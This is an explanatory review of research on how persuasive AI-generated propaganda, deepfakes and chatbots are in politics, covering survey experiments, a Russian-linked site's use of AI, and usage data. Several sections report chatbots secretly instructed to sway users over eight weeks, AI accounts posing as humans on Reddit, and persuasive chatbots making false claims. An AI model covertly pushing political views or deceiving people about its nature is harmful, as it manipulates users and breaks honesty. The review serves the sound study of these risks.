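Just before the Carter video, the researchers told some viewers that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others got a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and a third group got no warning. A control group saw the real footage, with slot machine noise covering the confession.

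| What people saw | Average guilt rating (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|
| Confession drowned out, no warning | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general reminder | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 |

The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, a reduction of a little over 60%. People who did not believe the warning accounted for only part of the remaining effect. In an earlier experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake. More than half of them still cited its content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty, compared with 12% of the control group.

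Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an alternative explanation for the result. Carter and his crime are fictional, so participants might reasonably have taken the confession as part of the story, just as a cinema audience can call a character a murderer without believing that anyone died. This explanation would not apply to voters judging a real official.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and some then watched an AI-generated woman on a podcast name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake, and its content probably false, again weakened the accusation without removing it. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a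 publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and voiceover only halved the effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people will fill a gap in a story with discredited information if they have nothing better, and participants had not been offered another driver. If that is right, some deepfakes will be easier to correct than others. Connolly could replace the false report of her withdrawal with the fact that she was still running, but an official falsely accused of taking a bribe can only deny it.

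The politician and his crime were fictional here too. Neither research team tested the same accusation in writing, and psychologists have long found that ordinary misinformation keeps influencing people after a correction, so these results do not show that deepfakes are unusually hard to discount.

The experiments suggest that a clear, specific label might remove half or more of a fake's immediate effect on viewers who notice it. Fewer people will notice labels in practice. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and a small tag beside a video gets less attention. Their warning also said the content was likely to be false, which a plain "made with AI" label does not. Even under labelling rules, foreign propagandists are unlikely to label their own work, so platforms would have to find it first.

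General warnings look worse. The reminder that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to call the deepfake fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings for the real confession as well, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings because they may make people distrust all video. Evidence is mixed on fact-checks, which viewers see after the video. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm, while Hameleers and colleagues found that fact-checks made viewers more sceptical of the clip but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

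### Quality of writing

Until recently, propagandists who wanted to write for a foreign audience needed people who knew the language well. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether a language model could replace them, run in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns that had probably come from Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda pieces as examples of style. The model wrote three new articles on each topic. The researchers then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with claims such as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall", some after reading an article and some without reading one.

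| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better instructions from a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, better instructions and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the propagandists', and with a little human help they were equally persuasive. The last row probably overstates GPT-3's performance. The researchers picked its best articles using results from the same survey, so some of them won by luck, and the propagandists got only one attempt per topic. The real propaganda was also a low standard to match, since only about half of readers thought it was well written.

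The jump from 24% to about 45% can't be fairly compared with the much smaller effects of campaign ads. Most people had probably never thought about Saudi funding for the wall, so one article could supply their whole opinion, and the researchers asked for that opinion right after people read it. Voters choosing between presidential candidates already know something about them.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, including the one by Goldstein and colleagues. Across 17,422 participants, AI was 0.02 SD more persuasive, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. The plausible range ran from 0.05 SD in favour of humans to 0.09 SD in favour of AI. By the rule of thumb in the first section, 0.09 SD is nearly four percentage points in a close race,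 while the average presidential ad gains less than one. The individual studies also disagreed a good deal, so AI could be considerably more or less persuasive than a human writer in a particular case.

The pool is also out of date. The search ended in May 2025, and all the one-off messages in the pool came from GPT-4 or older models. Five of the twelve comparisons involved conversations with a chatbot, which work differently from one-off messages. Today's models write much better, but their messages may not be much more persuasive. In the Swayable archive, production quality and other features of an ad were weak predictors of its effect.

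### Tailoring

Campaigns have long hoped to win votes by sending different messages to different people, a practice called microtargeting. AI makes the writing easier because it can produce a thousand versions as easily as one. Dobber and colleagues used their clip to test whether a tailored deepfake does more damage. Ratings fell clearly only among people with no religion, from 4.62 to 4.15, although the researchers had expected the joke about the crucifixion to offend Christians most.

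Among Christians who prayed at least once a week and had voted for the politician's party, those who saw the deepfake rated him 0.7 points lower than those who did not, and rated his party 1.2 points lower on an 11-point scale. But one group had only 14 people and the other had 10. The difference in ratings of the politician is statistically significant only under a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility of a chance difference in the other direction. The same experiment also found that non-religious viewers of the deepfake rated a populist party 1.2 points higher, though the clip never mentioned that party. Odd results like this turn up easily in groups this small.

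There is better evidence against large gains from tailoring. Tailoring is only worthwhile if it beats sending everyone the best single message, which requires different people to respond to different things. Coppock and colleagues found that the same presidential ads had similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents. Goldstein and colleagues likewise found that propaganda worked about equally well across parties, demographic groups and news habits. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) cites Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who found limits to how well language models personalise political messages. Only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis used personalisation, and it did so in conversation.

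Targeting seems to have worked for the Oregon letters about abortion rights, which relied on a survey of voters. A language model could have written the letters more cheaply, but the campaign would still have needed the survey to decide where to send them.

### Cheap production

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists, offers rare evidence of what happens when real propagandists adopt AI. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September they started using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, with the slant they wanted. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one about an article's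 critical tone towards American support for Ukraine.

After switching to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, on a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else, such as staffing, changed at the same time. They also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. The site had increased its output without becoming less persuasive or credible, although other outlets' writers had written the earlier articles.

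Wack and colleagues counted articles, not visits, so we don't know whether the rewritten news items gained readers, and there is some reason to doubt it. The site's successes were a dozen or so invented stories that tens of thousands of social media users repeated, including members of the US Congress. One was that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The thousands of rewritten news items were probably there to make the site look genuine.

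Output and audience are only loosely connected. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 posts, memes and other items a week at its peak in 2016, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. DC Weekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week between April and November 2023, including the months before it used AI. Publishing on that scale no longer takes hundreds of people, but an article still needs someone with an audience to pass it on. A 2.4-fold rise in output therefore doesn't justify forecasting a 2.4-fold rise in reach.

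Easily produced text could still help propagandists in other ways. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how they post the same message from many accounts, because people tend to find a repeated claim more believable. AI can reword the message each time, so that the copies look like the views of separate people. But in the experiment by Hameleers and colleagues, seeing the Pelosi deepfake twice damaged her standing among Americans more than seeing it once, without making the clip more believable.

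Cheap production also makes it easier for propagandists to recover from exposure. After the BBC and Clemson University revealed in December 2023 who was behind DC Weekly, its operators quickly set up several similar sites under new names.

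## How persuasive are AI chatbots in experiments?

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections within seconds, which an article on DC Weekly cannot do. Researchers have tested how much this adds to persuasion in survey experiments that mostly follow the same plan.

First, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then splits them into groups at random. One group has a short text conversation with a language model instructed to argue for one side. The control group chats with a model about something non-political or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the first group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the persuasion effect is the 9-point gap between them at the end. This does not mean that 9% of people changed sides, since many may have moved a little without switching.

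Researchers need the control group because participants' answers change even when nobody argues with them. Someone who carelessly picks a rating far from their usual view will probably pick one closer to it the second time. In many of these experiments the chatbot argues against the participant's first answer, so without a control group this change would look like persuasion.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

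In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest experiment of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science*. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Averaged across its versions, the chatbot moved people's views by 9.4 points. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants needed only two exchanges to be paid.

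Much of that effect would have happened without a conversation. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking to the same model added 2.9. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Conversation therefore made the AI about 50% more persuasive than a message alone. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear gain from interactive messages over a generic one, but that study was much smaller.

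Hackenburg and colleagues then varied how they built and instructed the chatbots.

| Change to the chatbot | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Software picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Extra training on the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be zero) | 7.3 |
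| Instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row describes reward modelling. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This made an open model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need access to the best commercial models.

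Training after the initial stage also mattered more than size among commercial models. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was about the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues predict a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from using a hundred times more computing power. They could not find a reliable link between size and persuasion among commercial models, whose developers use different, undisclosed training methods.

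Personal information did little to make the model more persuasive, even when the researchers gave it a participant's age, gender, party and own explanation of their view. No method of using the information added more than one point. This matches earlier evidence on microtargeting. Some techniques that work for human canvassers did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

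### Votes for candidates

The British participants were discussing policies, and opinions about policies change more easily than votes. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants rated their preference between candidates, exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one candidate politely and with facts, and then rated their preference again.

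| Contest | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's side, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2 to 3 on average; 3.9 among likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris model |
| Canadian election, 2025 | About 1,500 | Up to 10 among supporters of the other side |
| Polish election, 2025 | About 2,100 | Up to 10 among supporters of the other side |
| Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs | 500 | 10 or more |

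The averages come from Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary published with the experiment, and the figure for Trump voters comes from 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. He said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed their answer about how they would vote that day.

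The chatbots moved people who opposed the candidate more than people who supported the candidate. This may be partly because supporters had less room to move, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise only five points. The differences between contests follow the pattern in campaign experiments, where persuasion is weakest for famous presidential candidates and strongest on ballot measures. A forecaster who applied the Polish result to an American presidential race would probably overestimate the effect by a factor of two or more.

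### Beside advertising and human persuaders

Most of the gap in measured persuasion between chatbots and campaign ads disappears when researchers test both on the same population, with the same issue and question. Without that matching, a chatbot that moves opinion by 10 points looks more than ten times as powerful as the average presidential ad, which moves it by less than one. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed some Americans a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds, had others talk to a chatbot, and measured the share of each group that ended up on the side being argued for.

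| Topic | Ordinary message | AI conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| College tuition for illegal immigrants | 13.5 points (campaign video) | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| Opposing a $15 minimum wage | 5.9 (campaign video, earlier experiment) | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| British policy issues | 6.1 to 6.9 (AI-written text) | 9.0 to 10.5 | 1.5 |
| US president | 0.7 to 0.8 (ads, earlier experiments) | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

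The first row is the fairest comparison because the researchers assigned people at random to the video or the chatbot. A technical fault blanked out the minimum-wage video, so Chen and colleagues used a result from their previous study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The unadjusted figure would lower the ratio to 1.4. The last row is the weakest comparison because it covers different elections and slightly different questions. Overall, a conversation seems to persuade someone who has it between one and a half and four times as much as an ad does.

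Talking to a chatbot takes longer than watching a video. The median chatbot in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues wrote 614 words, which take a few minutes to read, so the video may have persuaded as much per minute. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, Claude 3.5, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between it and human campaign material. In the 2026 experiments, all seven newer models were more persuasive than the videos. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least.

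A better test is to compare a chatbot with a skilled person who can also reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of human persuader with leading models, on the same issues and by text. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. Fifty-six competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research.

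| Persuader | Shift compared with a non-political chat, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be luck. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments beat the average AI by more than chance would produce. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held it to a debater's speed and length, about 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

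Everyone wrote instead of speaking, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or facial expressions as they normally do. The result applies more to text messages and online chat than to door-to-door visits.

These effects fade, but not completely. A month after talking to GPT-4o, British participants kept 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion, and Vargiu and Nai report about a third for the candidate experiment. In the contest with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI effects were more durable than those of the early campaign contacts that faded to nothing by polling day, although these participants were not living through a campaign on the issue.

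The participants in these experiments had also agreed to talk about politics for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers had chatbots argue covertly during eight weeks of everyday use. The effect was about a tenth as large as that of one open conversation in a survey.

### Facts, true and false

AI may persuade better than people because it can supply more facts in the same conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between versions of the chatbot, and 75% among the commercial models.

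The researchers then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims with a model that could search the web, after confirming that its scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the changes that made a chatbot more persuasive usually made it less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told it to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot with every advantage combined would move people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

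The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was not more persuasive. Newer models may make fewer errors. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may therefore not be permanent, though this evidence comes from only one model.

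In the contest with experts, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Users therefore won't keep a persuasive chatbot accurate, so its accuracy depends on the people who build and instruct it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the persuasion comes from facts. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes a test by Lin and colleagues in which banning the chatbot from using facts cut its effect by more than half. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make the model worse at arguing. They gave their chatbots the same facts-and-evidence instruction that had worked in Britain. It helped Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 moved only 11 people in 100 with it, compared with 20 without it. Overall, the instruction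 made no difference. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Those in which the chatbot urged a concrete action were more persuasive, but this may be because chatbots suggest actions, such as signing a petition, only once the person has started to agree.

The contest with experts only partly supports the idea that AI persuades people by making more claims. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. But the coached debaters matched the slowed AI's effect with only about five claims per conversation. The number of claims probably explains much of the AI's advantage over people, though good debaters seem to persuade more with each claim.

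### From opinions to actions

Campaigns want votes and money more than agreement on a questionnaire. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

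The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Concentrating on facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. The strategy that combined all the others raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

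This does not show that opinions and actions are unrelated in any one person. With only eight strategies, a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed, and all eight had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation for opinions to predict. A better explanation is that opinions shifted mostly among people who did not support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, and different arguments suited each group.

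Experiments that measure only opinions could therefore miss a political effect, because a chatbot might win over very few opponents and still get many sympathisers to act. However, signing a petition during a paid survey is much easier than voting, and the 754 ads per person in Acronym's campaign had almost no effect on turnout.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI could also prompt people to donate money. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on donations.

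### What weakens the effect

People resist a chatbot more when they think it favours the opposing political party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, 28% less than the 1.20-point drop among those who read nothing. They also wrote more and argued back more, and 22% of them reversed their view completely, compared with 34% of those who read nothing.

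Politicians already accuse chatbots of bias, so chatbots may be less persuasive outside experiments than inside them. Such accusations can also make accurate chatbots less persuasive. In this experiment, ChatGPT argued for the view of most economists, and the bias warning made people less likely to accept it.

A neutral warning can do at least as much. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut the change in opinion by 48%. In points, the cut was about 2 from an average change of 8.4 without a warning, which is closer to a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so a forecaster should assume a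 reduction of a quarter to a half. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no further difference.

Researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive, but telling people that the chatbot is trying to persuade them does, both in these experiments and in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Awareness does not remove the effect, since participants in the candidate experiment by Lin and colleagues were still persuaded although, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

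General warnings about deepfakes also made people doubt a genuine video. Orchinik and Rand looked for a similar side effect from their warning and found that trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. They did not test whether the warning also makes people ignore a chatbot that corrects a falsehood, but the results on economic beliefs suggest that it might.

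## Do chatbots persuade people in everyday use?

Outside survey experiments, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, and they mostly want help with work or homework. Anyone who wanted to persuade them through a chatbot would have to wait for a relevant topic to come up or push politics into a conversation about something else. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested the first approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

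### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. In the summer of 2026, 4,423 people enrolled. Those who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks on the service, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so they would get used to it and come to trust it.

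In early August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view on universal basic income when the subject fitted | About autumn |
| Open | 632 | Ordinary | Argued at length against the user's view on universal basic income |
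| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because conversations about jobs, money or automation offer natural openings to raise it. They instructed the covert chatbot to mention the idea in passing at most once per conversation, with a sentence or two for or against it, and not to raise it if no opening arose. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

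After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinion by 0.034 SD in the direction it argued, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. The open conversation gained 21 percentage points for its side. The covert chatbot gained 1 point, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so it may have gained nothing. The researchers asked about basic income every week and saw no sign of an effect building up.

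### Why the covert effect was small

Many people in the covert group never received the message. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

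The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, the average difference between everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including those who never saw its argument, and everyone who was not. This is the right number for forecasting what would happen if a company gave such an instruction to a chatbot with millions of users, because many of them would never see the argument either.

To find out how persuasive the argument was for people who did receive it, researchers estimate a complier effect, the average effect on people who received the message because of their assignment. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the other 49% were unaffected, the whole average must come from the 51%:

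0.034 = 0.51 × complier effect + 0.49 × 0

The complier effect is therefore about 0.07 SD. This assumes that the hidden instruction could change opinions only through conversations that argued the assigned side. Some people saw only a hedged mention of basic income, which does not count towards the 51 points. If those mentions also changed opinions a little, the true effect per person reached would be slightly smaller.

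Rarity therefore explains only part of the gap. If the covert argument had worked as well as the open conversation on the people who received it, the intent-to-treat effect would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36), five times the measured effect.

The covert chatbot was probably less persuasive than the open one partly because it said less about basic income. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The covert arguments against basic income were also tentative, since the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. This may be why the covert chatbot moved supporters of basic income by only 0.022 SD and opponents by 0.057 SD, whereas supporters were easier to move in the open conversation.

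A pilot on a different subject suggests that hidden instructions work better when the conversation is mainly about the subject they cover. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly told either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction it was 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero.

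That fading also affects the main comparison. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the results and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

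The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD faded as much in a month as the effect of the British conversations with GPT-4o, it would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.15 SD, about four times the covert effect instead of ten. A forecaster should probably use something like the smaller ratio for a conversation held a month before a vote, because a hidden instruction can keep operating until polling day.

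Repetition did not seem to increase the effect. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would offer. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the chatbot was no more persuasive with them. With an effect this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from repetition.

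### What users noticed

The covert group was slightly more suspicious of the chatbot than the control group. On five-point scales, its members rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, by 0.13 and 0.14 points. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion would hurt a company commercially, and that arguing harder would hurt it more.

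The evidence that covert persuasion drives users away is thin so far. People in the covert group said they would use the service less in future, but during the experiment they trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages. They would also have lost money by leaving. There is better evidence that arguing harder would put users off more. People rated the open chat more than 1.5 standard deviations higher than a chat about autumn on how much it tried to persuade them. The researchers also used the open instruction to generate new replies to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67% of the pairs.

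### How far the result can be stretched

Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would usually be. Velez and colleagues picked a subject on which people's views are easy to change, paid participants to keep talking, and steered them towards economics when too few chances to persuade them came up. A chatbot instructed to persuade people about abortion would have had almost no chance to do so, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations. Immigration came up in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%.

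Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than a determined propagandist could achieve. The researchers relied only on a deliberately restrained instruction, and did not train the model to persuade or use reward modelling to choose its replies. Most conversations probably used DeepSeek V3.2, the less persuasive of the two models on offer, because it was the default and only 28% of participants ever switched to Claude Sonnet 5. In a survey experiment before the launch, DeepSeek moved people's views on basic income by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. Participants had also agreed to join a study that might show them persuasive information, so they may have been more guarded than ordinary users.

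The experiment covered only one issue, basic income. It did not test a chatbot that leaned left or right on every subject, which would have many more opportunities to persuade people but would also be easier for outsiders to detect. The sample leaned Democratic (51%, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states) and 83% had voted in 2024, so the results are weaker evidence about people who ignore politics.

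The result is most useful for forecasting the effect of a cautious operator promoting a single cause, for which 0 to 0.07 SD is a reasonable range. It is much weaker evidence about an operator who doesn't mind being noticed.

### People who asked for an argument

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes how University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, from November 2024 to March 2025. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider. The researchers used AI-powered accounts to comment on 1,061 posts without telling anyone that a machine had written the comments. The test is contested largely because the posters had never agreed to take part.

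The AI's comments earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments. When the researchers also gave the model guesses about the poster's age, gender, location and politics, the rate was 18%, so personal information again made little difference. A model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past earned them only 9% of the time.

The 3% is easy to beat because it includes every hasty reply on the forum, while the AI wrote 16 drafts for each post and submitted the best. But the AI also did better than about 96% of the forum's most experienced commenters, so hasty replies don't fully explain its advantage. More worryingly, the researchers discarded more than half of the posts because someone had later deleted them, which left 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported success rate is too high. A delta shows only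 that someone reconsidered part of a view that day.

The results of the Reddit test and the eight-week experiment are compatible. In Zaller's terms, the Reddit posters were certain to receive the message and had said in advance that they were willing to accept it. People like that are easy to persuade, by machines or by other people, and a forecaster needs to know how common they are. Few people post an opinion in order to have it challenged, but people who ask a chatbot about an election may also be open to changing their minds.

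### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

For most of the year, people rarely talk to chatbots about elections. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in late September (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections roughly every 20 weeks. Politics, public policy or social issues of any kind came up in 5.75% of the conversations.

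Estimates of how often people discuss politics with chatbots vary a lot with the definition of a political conversation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (Free Systems, 2026) estimates that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May were political, counting only those whose main subject was politics. Just 3% of these ended in advice or a recommendation. Other chatbots may attract more political talk. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that 5% to 18% of queries in collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political. Most of those were factual questions too.

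Data from politically quiet weeks understate how often chatbots have an opportunity to persuade people. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures.

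Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That may be true in September, but the Election Day pattern suggests the opposite for obscure contests, where even engaged voters often know nothing about the candidates and campaign messages have worked best. The effect of advice given that day also has no time to fade before people vote. An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to favour a side, so these conversations show where a biased one would have the most influence, but not that anyone was misled.

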